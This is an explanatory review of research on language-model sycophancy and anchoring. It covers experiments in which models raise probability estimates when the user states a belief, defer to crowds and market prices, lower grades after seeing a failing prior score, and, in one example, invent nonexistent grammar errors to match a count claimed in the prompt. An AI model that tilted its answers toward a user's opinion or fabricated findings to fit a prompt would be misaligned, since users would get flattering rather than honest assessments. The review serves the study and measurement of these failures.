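The researchers measured the effect of an opinion by asking for the posterior in three ways. The neutral prompt began "Suppose we know that the following happens" and gave the evidence. The second prompt said that a person, whose name was drawn from a list of popular first names, believed the outcome would occur because of that evidence. The third replaced the name with "I" to attribute the belief to the user.

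They measured the movement between these prompts in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 25% has −1.10. On this scale Bayes' rule becomes an addition:

log-odds of posterior = log-odds of prior + ln[P(E | X) / P(E | not X)]

In the bargaining example, the prior of 0.4 has log-odds of −0.41. The evidence is twice as likely with a deal as without one, so it adds ln 2, or 0.69, for a total of about 0.29. The same evidence would add 0.69 to the log-odds of any other prior, but the change in percentage points would depend on the prior. A rise from 95% to 99% takes about eight times as much evidence, in log-odds, as a rise from 50% to 55%.

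Suppose the model answers the three prompts as follows.

| Prompt | Probability of a deal | Log-odds | Increase from the previous prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 57% | 0.29 | – |
| Evidence and a third party's belief | 65% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Evidence and the user's belief | 75% | 1.10 | 0.48 |

The increase of 0.33 may be reasonable, since another person's opinion can be informative. The further increase of 0.48 is the user effect, which appears only when the opinion is the user's. Atwell and colleagues suspect that even the first increase includes some sycophancy, because a prompt that quotes only one side may hint at what the user thinks.

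### How far the models moved

The table gives the average shifts for six models when they stated a probability directly at temperature 0. The last column shows what a 50% estimate becomes after the user effect.

| Model | Shift from a third party's belief | User effect | A 50% estimate after the user effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 65% |
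| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 52% |

All six user effects are statistically significant, but they differ in size by a factor of 17. In the two Llama models, a third party's belief had almost no effect, while the user's had a large one. In GPT-4o-mini, a third party's belief was enough to produce about four fifths of the total shift of 0.398. Measuring that model's user effect without the third-party prompt would have overstated it about fivefold, because the whole shift would have been attributed to the user.

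The effect sizes also depend on how the researchers collected the answers. When they sampled five answers per question at a higher temperature, the user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.350 in Llama 3.2 1B and rose from 0.069 to 0.115 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect remained positive and significant in every model.

### When pressure reduces the error

The shifts don't reveal whether the opinion made the models' answers worse. For that, Atwell and colleagues calculated the Bayesian error, which is the typical distance between the posterior a model states and the one its other answers imply. (They used the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.)

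The errors were already large when nobody expressed an opinion, ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral. An error of 0.20 is like a model answering 77% when its own numbers imply 57%. Adding the user's belief raised the error by 0.059 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.037 in Llama 3.2 3B, and made no significant difference in the other four models. With five sampled answers, adding the belief lowered the error by 0.042 in Mistral and 0.096 in GPT-4o-mini.

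A user's stated belief can reduce a model's error, because some models update too little on the evidence. Suppose such a model says 45% in the bargaining example, where its own numbers imply 57%. If the user's belief moves the estimate to 55%, the error falls from 12 points to 2. Atwell and colleagues call this a "compensatory distortion", since the answer improves for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

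They then separated cases where the model had overshot its Bayesian answer from cases where it had fallen short, counting only those in which the user's belief raised the estimate. The error rose in all six models when they had overshot, by 0.03 to 0.21 with direct questions, and fell in all six when they had fallen short, by 0.09 to 0.36.

The rise in error follows from how the group was selected, although the paper presents it as a confirmed hypothesis. If a model's estimate is already above its Bayesian answer, moving it further up must increase the error. The fall in error in the second group is a real finding, because a strong enough push would have moved the estimates so far past the Bayesian answer that the error rose instead.

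The fall also depends on whether the user agrees with the evidence. In the conversation and morality tasks, the evidence was written to favour the outcome and the user always believed in that outcome, so the evidence and the social pressure pushed the estimate in the same direction. A user who rejected the evidence would have moved a cautious model further from its Bayesian answer, but the experiment included no such user.

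### Coherent answers can be wrong

Bayes' rule tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. A model that answered 50% to every question would be useless, but it would show no user effect and no Bayesian error, since a prior of 0.5 and two likelihoods of 0.5 imply a posterior of 0.5.

A coherent update may still be inaccurate if it starts from a bad prior. Where the true outcomes were available, Atwell and colleagues scored the models' priors with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The priors scored 0.296, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. People can also update coherently without becoming more accurate. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed mathematically that a Bayesian reasoner grows more confident,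 but no more correct, when a chatbot supplies only examples that fit the reasoner's current theory.

The likelihoods are also hard to estimate. For Anna's case, the researchers had to ask something like "If skipping the wedding was moral, what is the probability that Anna supports three children?" Few people would have a considered answer. For the cultural task, the model had to give the probability that a scene took place in a particular country, which is tiny for most countries. If the model rounds 1.4% and 0.7% to 1% each, evidence that should double the odds leaves them unchanged.

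In 6.3% of cases, the model's numbers gave the evidence a probability of zero, which makes Bayes' rule divide by zero, so the researchers excluded these cases. In another 16.7%, the implied posterior was exactly 0 or 1. A large Bayesian error may therefore come from a poor likelihood estimate, even when the model's own posterior is sensible. This weakens the error results more than the measured shifts, which compare posteriors directly without using likelihoods.

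### How much a user's belief should count

The error measure also uses the posterior implied by the evidence alone as its target, even when the prompt includes the user's belief, so a model that sensibly gave weight to a well-informed user's opinion would score worse. The user effect avoids this problem by comparing the user with a third party, but this comparison is only fair if the two deserve equal weight.

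Bayes' rule can show when a user's belief should change the odds more than a third party's. If someone is right about yes/no questions with probability r, and their opinion is independent of the other evidence, it should multiply the odds of the answer they favor by r / (1 − r). In the bargaining example, the third party's belief multiplied the odds of a deal by 1.39, which would be correct for someone who is right 58% of the time. The user's belief multiplied them by 2.25, which would be correct for someone who is right 69% of the time. The model's answers are coherent if it has evidence that users are right that much more often than strangers.

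A user's opinion sometimes deserves more weight than a stranger's. A person who pastes in a negotiation may be one of the negotiators, while a stranger called Emma has no stated connection to it. But in these prompts, the reason given for the opinion is evidence the model already has, so the opinion adds little, whoever holds it. A user effect of 0.07, as in Claude Haiku 4.5, could easily be a fair allowance for what users tend to know. An effect of 1.16 multiplies the odds by 3.2, which is hard to defend when the user has offered no new evidence.

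The neutral prompt presents the evidence as known, but the other two mention it only as somebody's reason for a belief, and a model might reasonably doubt it. The shift from the neutral prompt to the third party's belief therefore combines the influence of an opinion with a loss of confidence in the evidence, which could explain why the shift was slightly negative in the Llama models. The user effect does not have this problem because its two prompts differ only in who holds the belief.

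Atwell and colleagues also tried a format that asked how many times out of ten the model would say the outcome was true. In the conversation task, all three prompts in this format kept the words "Suppose we know". When the prompt changed from neutral to one stating the user's belief, the log-odds rose in four models, stayed the same in Mistral and fell by 0.80 in Llama 3.2 1B. But these figures combine all three tasks, and this format produced the least coherent answers, so we can't tell from them how much the wording matters.

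### Users who know nothing the model doesn't

Another way to deal with informative opinions is to choose questions on which users are unlikely to have private knowledge. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) does this with 349 claims about the world, such as whether daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression scores by more than a certain amount. Two language models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 32 user prompts for each claim, ranging from sceptical to convinced. The same models then checked the prompts, and the researchers dropped any in which either model found new evidence.

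The tested models replied in prose, without stating a probability. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash also acted as judges, estimating how probable the writer of each prompt and reply seemed to find the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's log-odds. It resembles the weight on a suggestion, in that a score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves, on average, a fifth as far as the user's.

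| Model | Score in conversation | Score when the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

Suppose a user seems 80% sure of a claim instead of 20%. If a model's replies centre on 50%, its stated probability would rise from about 40% to about 60% at a score of 28, and from 27% to 73% at a score of 70.

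The second column covers prompts in which the user assumes the claim is true and asks for a piece of work. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who states that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. They kept only tasks where a false premise would matter. All 18 models in the full set scored higher on tasks than in conversation, including Claude Fable 5, whose conversational score was indistinguishable from zero.

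The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. One of the two judging models, used alone, gave every tested model a task score 6 to 34 points higher than the other judge did. The score also has no third-party condition, so it can't show whether a stranger's view would have moved the models just as much. Botas and colleagues point out that a model that never changed its answers would score very well.

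### Sycophancy or ordinary updating

Researchers disagree about what sycophancy is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (October 2026) argue that researchers have put too much emphasis on the user. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in a prompt, and on this view sycophancy occurs when they give too much weight to one kind, the user's assertion.

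One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) with multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. The researchers added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. Experts and textbooks changed the models' answers far more often than users did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a credible source backed two different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

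The user still had more influence than a friend or another unqualified person. This is the same user effect that Atwell and colleagues found, in much newer models and with a different measure. The two papers disagree about its cause.

Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and checked that the models understood the difference. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in both conditions. This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please whoever would read them. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because training that rewards agreement could leave a habit that operates no matter who reads the answer.

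Other evidence comes from inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, the researchers identified 1,000 weights (the adjustable values that a model learns in training) and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with outside sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. By comparison, repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the original selection. So the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights, but many of the weights selected were not shared. A general updating process that gives the user extra influence would fit both this result and the user effect.

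A model can look unsycophantic because it resists suggestions from any source. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

### When claimed expertise makes no difference

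If a model treats a user's opinion as evidence and updates on it, it should give an expert's opinion more weight than a beginner's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found almost no such difference in seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters. When the prompt included a wrong opinion from the user, the models chose the user's answer to multiple-choice questions 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Inside Llama-3.1-8B, the prompts for different levels of expertise produced nearly identical activations.

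Grammatical person mattered more. The models agreed with "I believe" 13.6 points more often on average than with "they believe", even when the prompts described the same expertise. This again resembles the user effect, and it is hard to describe as weighing evidence because the preference for "I" didn't depend on what either person knew.

One possible reason for the conflict with Shapira and colleagues is that they tested far more capable models. Another is that the prompt in one experiment reported a professor's answer, while the user in the other claimed to be an expert, which anyone can do. Neither paper tested a frontier model with a user who claims expertise.

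Multiple-choice answers could also hide an effect of expertise that numeric answers would reveal. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer in dollars, its answers clearly differed between McKinsey and an intern.

Models also update too much when no user is involved. Kumaran and colleagues presented advice as coming from another language model and stated in the prompt how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time, so the correct update could be calculated. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and the adviser is 70% accurate. The model's confidence should rise to 90% if the adviser agrees and fall to 63% if it disagrees. Both changes are the same size in log-odds, 0.85. The tested models instead gave disagreement much more weight than agreement.

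Atwell and colleagues tested only users who agreed with the evidence, so they may have missed the kind of opinion that shifts models' estimates most. Their design could also tell the model how often the person giving an opinion is right. If the model gave more weight to a user who is right 70% of the time than to a stranger with the same record, a guess about who knows more could not explain the difference.

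## Forecasts made with the crowd's view in the prompt

A crowd of forecasters has a track record, which the user or stranger in a prompt usually lacks. On the website Metaculus, hundreds of people estimate the probability of the same event, and the median of their estimates tends to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.55 implies a probability of about 55%. A model often becomes more accurate when it moves its estimate towards these figures, so a shift isn't necessarily bias. Judging whether a shift is excessive requires knowing how much weight the crowd deserves.

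### GPT-4 and Claude 2 with a human median

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast the answers to 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The events had not happened yet, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Each model first gave a range of probabilities, such as 40% to 55%, and the researchers used the midpoint as its forecast. They then gave the model the human median and asked it to revise its forecast if appropriate. In the prompt, they mentioned research suggesting that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd, but added that crowds are sometimes wrong.

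The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30.

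| | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Brier score after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of a plain average of first forecast and median | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Average width of the range, before and after | 17.8 → 14.2 points | 11.7 → 8.3 points |

Both models became significantly more accurate with the human median in the prompt, but they used it less well than a plain average would have. Averaging the median with each model's first forecast was slightly more accurate, and this difference was also significant.

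Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the models moved further when their first forecast was further from the median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. These correlations don't show how much weight the models gave the crowd, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way to the median would have a correlation of 1, and so would one that always moved nine tenths of the way. Some correlation would also appear if a model ignored the median and answered again from scratch, because an unusually high first forecast is far from the median and likely to be followed by a lower one. The experiment had no control in which the models reconsidered their forecasts without seeing a median.

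The forecast ranges narrowed when the human median lay inside them. Claude Haiku 4.5's T-shirt prices also bunched together when McKinsey endorsed its usual price, although the endorsement added no new facts. The narrowing is better justified for the forecasts because the median summarizes many people's research. But nobody can look up the true probability of a single event, so there is no direct way to check whether the narrower ranges still contained it.

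GPT-4 and Claude 2 are also very old models. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson found that the best bots and professional forecasters were statistically tied.

### A good score that adds nothing

Once a model has seen the crowd's figure, its Brier score no longer shows how much the model itself contributed. Suppose a market prices ten events at 90% each, and nine of them happen. A model that copies the price scores

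(9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.09.

This is far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but anyone who already has the price learns nothing from the model.

Now suppose that another model never sees the price. It gives 60% to each of the nine events that happen and 20% to the one that doesn't, which earns a worse score of 0.148. Yet a mixture of 70% market price and 30% this model's forecast scores 0.080, better than the market alone, while mixing the market with the copy scores 0.09 in any proportion. The less accurate model is more useful than the copy because it gave a lower probability to the event that didn't happen than to the others.

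A low score can also come from an easy set of questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked models about resolved Polymarket questions without giving them prices or any other context. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question would have scored about 0.216, so the models improved on that by only 0.024 to 0.033.

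A model's score with the crowd's figure in the prompt needs two comparisons. Comparing it with the same model's score without the figure measures the gain from the crowd, and comparing it with the score of the crowd's figure alone measures what the model adds.

### Prices alongside the news

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news summaries and the latest market prices. The researchers compared forecasts on 1,367 events from Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. The market had a Brier score of 0.187. GPT-5 scored 0.184, Grok-4 0.189, Claude Sonnet 4 0.194, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.197 and Llama-4-Scout 0.219.

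Each model could read the market price in its prompt, so a score close to the market's is weak evidence of independent skill. GPT-5 did more than copy the price. Its stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the market, and copying would have produced the market's gap. Llama-4-Scout would have improved its score by 0.032 if it had repeated the price it was given.

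Several models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but fell behind it in the final hours. Yang and colleagues attribute the late reversal to traders reacting faster to news. But the prompt contained recent prices, which already reflected most of that reaction, so the models probably also lost accuracy by moving away from those prices.

On 100 of the events, the researchers tested models with both prices and news, with only one, and with neither. Averaged over models, forecasts were best with both and worst with neither. So prices help, and at least some models could combine them with news.

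Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, measured the separate contributions more precisely. They used 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call, such as "tariff" at Coca-Cola. They gave GPT-5.1 the transcript of the company's previous call, up to 100 news items and, in some versions, the market price a week before the upcoming call.

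| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the question only | 0.2635 |
| GPT-5.1 with news | 0.2372 |
| GPT-5.1 with news and transcript | 0.1991 |
| The same, with the price added as plain text | 0.1674 |
| The same, with the price as a baseline to assess | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% GPT-5.1's assessment of it | 0.1392 |

Adding the market price as one more line of text improved the score by 0.0317. The score improved by another 0.0204 when the prompt instead asked the model to decide whether the market was too high, too low or fair, and then to give its own probability.

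Kim and colleagues conclude that the second gain comes from reasoning about the price. But in the same prompt, they also told the model that the market is often right and that it should "lean toward market price" when uncertain. Simply copying the price would have scored 0.1402, better than either prompt. So the gain could come from following the market more closely, without any better reasoning about when the market is wrong.

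The cases of open disagreement support this simpler reading. GPT-5.1 and the market were on opposite sides of 50% in 70 of the 856 cases, and the market was right in 42 of them. The researchers emphasize that the model did better when the price was between 50% and 60%, but it was right in only 17 of those 30 cases, which could easily be luck. When the price was above 70%, the model was right in 1 of 14 cases.

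The last row of the table shows how little the model added. Replacing its text-based forecast with the market price lowers the Brier score by 0.0589. Mixing the model back in lowers it by a further 0.0010, and the paper gives no margin of error for this difference. (One sentence in the paper puts the market's score at 0.1441, which would make the gain larger, but its tables have 0.1402.)

### An agent that starts from the crowd's figure

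Newer systems search for their own evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested an agent that takes up to ten steps, such as a web search, and updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence after each one. On questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, the prompt also included the crowd's estimate.

Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. On 200 questions, the crowd's figure alone scored 81.5, and the agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the crowd's figure, scored 83.8. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.034 and 0.026, which are much lower than those in Prophet Arena, mainly because the questions were easier. Only 12% resolved "yes", so answering 12% every time would have scored about 67.

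The agent's lead of 2.3 points over the crowd was not significant. It came entirely from one of the two batches of questions, where the agent was 5.1 points ahead, while in the other it was 0.1 behind. Part of the lead may have come from market prices newer than the one in the prompt rather than from the agent's own analysis, because the agent could look up recent price histories on Polymarket and Manifold, which supplied 170 of the 200 questions.

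Murphy also ran the agent without the crowd's figure. Murphy calls the gain from adding the figure substantial but shows its size only in a chart.

Simpler agents, which had the same search tools and the crowd's estimate but kept no running summary, scored 78.9 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.1 with Gemini 3 Flash and 80.4 with GPT-5.4. The crowd's estimate alone scored 81.5, so these agents lost accuracy by departing from it. Adding the summary raised both Gemini models' scores above the crowd's but did not help GPT-5.4.

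### How much weight the crowd deserves

The results so far suggest that models often follow a good crowd too little. This can be made precise. Let D be the average squared difference between the model's forecasts and the crowd's. If a mixture gives the model a weight of w and the crowd the rest, its Brier score is

w × (model's score) + (1 − w) × (crowd's score) − w × (1 − w) × D.

The last term is the benefit of combining two forecasts that make different errors. The mixture scores best when

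w = 1/2 − (model's score − crowd's score) / (2D).

If the model and the crowd are equally accurate and sometimes disagree, each should get half the weight. If the crowd is more accurate, the model should get less, and if the model's calculated weight is zero or below, the forecast should use the crowd's figure alone.

The published scores in the study by Kim and colleagues give a D of about 0.0145, so the model's assessment typically differed from the price by 12 percentage points. The best weight for the model is then about 0.27, close to the 0.3 that the researchers chose. This weight applies to forecasts that already relied on the price, so a forecast made without the price might need a different weight.

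Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, provide a better case because they hid the market price, which a model could copy. They recorded web search results for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and removed any result that showed the question's price. Four models then forecast from the remaining evidence. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the market and 0.205 for an equal mixture of the two. The formula gives the models' average a weight of about zero.

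The researchers also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash with the price visible. It kept about half of its disagreement with the market, which amounts to a weight of roughly 0.5 on the price, and it rarely copied the price outright. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. If Gemini's own forecasts deserved as little weight as the four-model average, it should have moved almost all the way. (The comparison is not perfectly clean. In the version with prices, Gemini could also trade, and it saw its own position.)

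One question, whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week, shows why a market price can deserve so much trust. Every search service returned projections of 46,000 or less, but the market put the probability at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Someone in the market apparently had access to sales data missing from the search results, so a model that relied only on those results would have made a reasonable but wrong forecast.

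The models were sometimes right to disagree with the market. When reviews of a new release pushed its average score above a threshold of 90, the models found the reviews and raised their forecasts sharply, while the market price stayed below 50%. But such cases were too rare to make betting against the market profitable. Tao and colleagues simulated buying $1 of whichever side a model favoured whenever its forecast differed from the market price by more than five points, then selling two days later. These trades lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar, partly because of trading costs and partly because prices tended to move further from the models' forecasts.

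Some market prices should get less weight than others. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) fitted the best mixture of their system's forecasts and market prices for two sets of questions. On heavily traded markets, the system's forecasts got about a third of the weight, and the mixture beat either alone. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark that Murphy also used, the system beat the market, and adding the market price did not improve its forecasts.

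The age of the crowd's figure may explain part of this difference. ForecastBench stores reference values when it creates its questions, and in Murphy's examples it did so ten days before the forecasts were due. If the market prices are equally old, a system that reads the latest news has an advantage it would not have over live traders. A model that weights every crowd equally will therefore rely too much on some and too little on others.

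### How to test for undue deference

All these experiments showed models the crowd's real figure. When that figure is accurate, a model that follows it blindly may give the same answer as one that checks it against the evidence. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving a false figure. Suppose the market is at 70% and the articles in the prompt support about the same probability, but the researchers tell the model that the market is at 30%. A model that follows blindly will drop to about 30%, while one that weighs the articles will stay higher.

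Some movement would still be reasonable because the model can't know that the figure is false. As in the album case, a market can be right even when all the available text supports the opposite conclusion. So the size of the shift after one false figure isn't enough to prove that the model defers too much.

Researchers can learn more by showing a model the same figure under different labels. In the following invented example, the model's neutral estimate is 60% and every prompt contains the figure 20%.

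| Source of the 20% in the prompt | Estimate | Weight on the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A random-number generator | 58% | 0.05 |
| One anonymous forecaster | 52% | 0.20 |
| A market with $500 in trades | 36% | 0.60 |
| A market with $5 million in trades | 34% | 0.65 |

The first row shows the effect of the number alone, so most of the shift in the last two rows comes from the label. The model's estimate also shifts almost as much toward a tiny market's forecast as toward a huge one's. That would suggest undue deference, because the word "market" affects the estimate more than the market's likely accuracy does. Bajaj and Tiganj's results with unanimous "experts" raise the same concern.

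As with users and strangers, a stricter version would tell the model how accurate each source has been. If a crowd and a single forecaster had the same Brier score on the same past questions, any extra shift in the model's forecast towards the crowd would be because it is a crowd. The single forecaster could also be another language model, though models that influence one another raise further problems.

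Researchers could then compare the weight the model gives the crowd's forecast with the best weight. To find the best weight, they would need to apply the formula above to a set of resolved questions with real crowd figures. If it is 0.7, a model that uses 0.95 defers too much and one that uses 0.5 defers too little. Gemini also deferred too little when it gave a weight of 0.5 to a market whose best weight was close to 1.

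The design has to avoid a few traps:

- **False figures should lie both above and below the neutral estimate.** In a separate test of twelve models, Schoenegger and colleagues found that forecasts averaged 57%, although only 45% of the events happened. A false figure that is too low could improve such forecasts by accident.
- **The model must not find the real price.** In ForecastGym, the filter for market prices removed 6.5% of all search results. Without a similar filter, a model with web access could discover that the figure in its prompt is wrong.
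- **The figure should appear before the first forecast in some runs and after it in others.** Schoenegger and colleagues showed the median after the first forecast, while Kim and colleagues put the price in the first prompt. The T-shirt experiment found large differences between the two orders.

A warning against relying too much on the crowd would be another condition to test, but whether such warnings work is a separate question.

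### The crowd's mood

Crowds also influence forecasts through the tone of news articles and social-media posts. A market price of 55% is a claim about a probability, which researchers can compare with outcomes. A hundred excited posts about a company make no such claim, and a forecaster has to decide what, if anything, they imply. (The statement that 80% of posts are optimistic is closer to a crowd number than to a mood, although it measures opinion and is not a probability that the event will happen.)

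None of the forecasting experiments described above separates the effect of tone from the effect of information. When Kim and colleagues added news to the bare question, GPT-5.1's Brier score improved from 0.2635 to 0.2372, but the articles contained facts as well as tone. Positive coverage usually follows good results, so even a strong correlation between the tone of the news and a model's forecasts would not show that tone had an effect of its own.

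To isolate the effect of mood, researchers would have to rewrite the same facts in different moods. For example, if a company's revenue grew by 3% when analysts had expected 4%, a cheerful version might report that revenue "climbed again, just short of forecasts", and a gloomy one that growth "limped in below expectations". Both would include the two percentages, and independent readers would check that neither version added or dropped a fact. The effect of mood would be the difference between the model's forecasts for the two versions. Botas and colleagues used a similar method with messages from individual users, which ranged from sceptical to convinced without adding evidence.

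Fifty posts that repeat one rumour make a mood look widespread but contain little more information than the first post. ForecastGym merges near-duplicate search results for this reason. An experiment could show a model one post, then the same claim in fifty different wordings, and measure how much further the forecast moves.

Even a pure mood effect would not always be a mistake, because mood can help cause the event. If investors are excited about a share today, some of them may buy it tomorrow, so their excitement is evidence about next week's price. Excitement is much weaker evidence about how many ships will pass through the Panama Canal, one of the questions in ForecastGym. An experiment should therefore include both kinds of question. If equally excited posts shift a model's forecast of canal traffic as much as its forecast of a share price, the model is probably responding to the tone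 itself.

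## Scores and estimates after seeing other answers

Many systems pass one language model's judgment to another. A model grading a text may see the score from an earlier round, and models working as a team may compare estimates before they settle on one. A second judgment is useful only if it adds information to the first. If a grader shifts its score towards the previous one, the two scores agree more closely without becoming more reliable.

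### Grading with an earlier score in view

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight grading models on 20 texts: summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the texts and was instructed to make them competent but not exceptional. The graders scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

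The plainest prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Another added that the text was a revision. The full version also included an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always a failing mark unrelated to the text's quality. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures, making 192,000 requests and getting 185,271 usable scores. The table compares the full version with the plainest one.

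| Grading model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in the average score was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the fall doesn't predict the change in the acceptance rate very well, because acceptance depends on how many scores lie close to 4. Gemma's average fell much less than DeepSeek-R1's, but its acceptance rate fell more.

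Nothing in the prompt indicated that the prior score was random, and a low score from another grader is normally some evidence. But the prompt described the text as a revision, so the prior score applied to an earlier draft, and the grader had the full text of the new one. In a closer test on one summary, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 4.25 to 3.82 when the prior scores averaged about 2.5, which amounts to a weight of 0.24 on the earlier draft's score.

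Kapetanovic and colleagues describe the response as "threshold-like", meaning that a failing prior score affects the new score but its exact value hardly matters. Their main evidence comes from a piece of creative writing that GPT-4.1 scored 5.00 with the plain prompt and about 4.36 when shown a prior score. The probability that the new score began with a 4 was almost 1 whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. However, this measure misses any movement between 4.0 and 4.9. On the summary, where the researchers used the whole score, GPT-4.1 had an anchoring index of 0.27, meaning that its score rose by that amount for each extra point in the prior score.

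The experiment also had no passing prior scores and no prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place, so it can't separate the effect of the number itself from the effect of saying that the text had failed before.

Neither of two remedies tried on the same summary reduced the drop. Asking GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring increased it from 0.43 to 0.63. A warning to disregard prior scores left it at 0.46, although the size of the prior score no longer made a difference. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages from a compliance system into three categories. A wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% without the warning, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. The most reliable remedy is to leave the earlier judgment out of the prompt.

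### A stated number of errors

A number in the prompt can also change how many mistakes a model reports. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 four-sentence passages from a grammar-correction dataset, each with three to seven known errors. Yang told the models that the text had "exactly" a certain number of errors and asked them to find those errors. The number was two too high in one version of the prompt and two too low in another.

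The reported counts differed by 3.74 for GPT-4o, 3.61 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.29 for GPT-5.4, which gives anchoring indices of 0.82 to 0.94. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the differences were only 0.21 and 0.14. But the Gemini models reported about two to three errors too few under every prompt, so they were not more accurate.

These high indices probably reflect instruction-following as well as anchoring. The prompt presents the count as a fact and asks for that many errors, so a model that was only following instructions would produce the same result, and Yang does not separate the two. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt claimed six, it listed the same error and five invented ones, four of which were spaces that did not exist.

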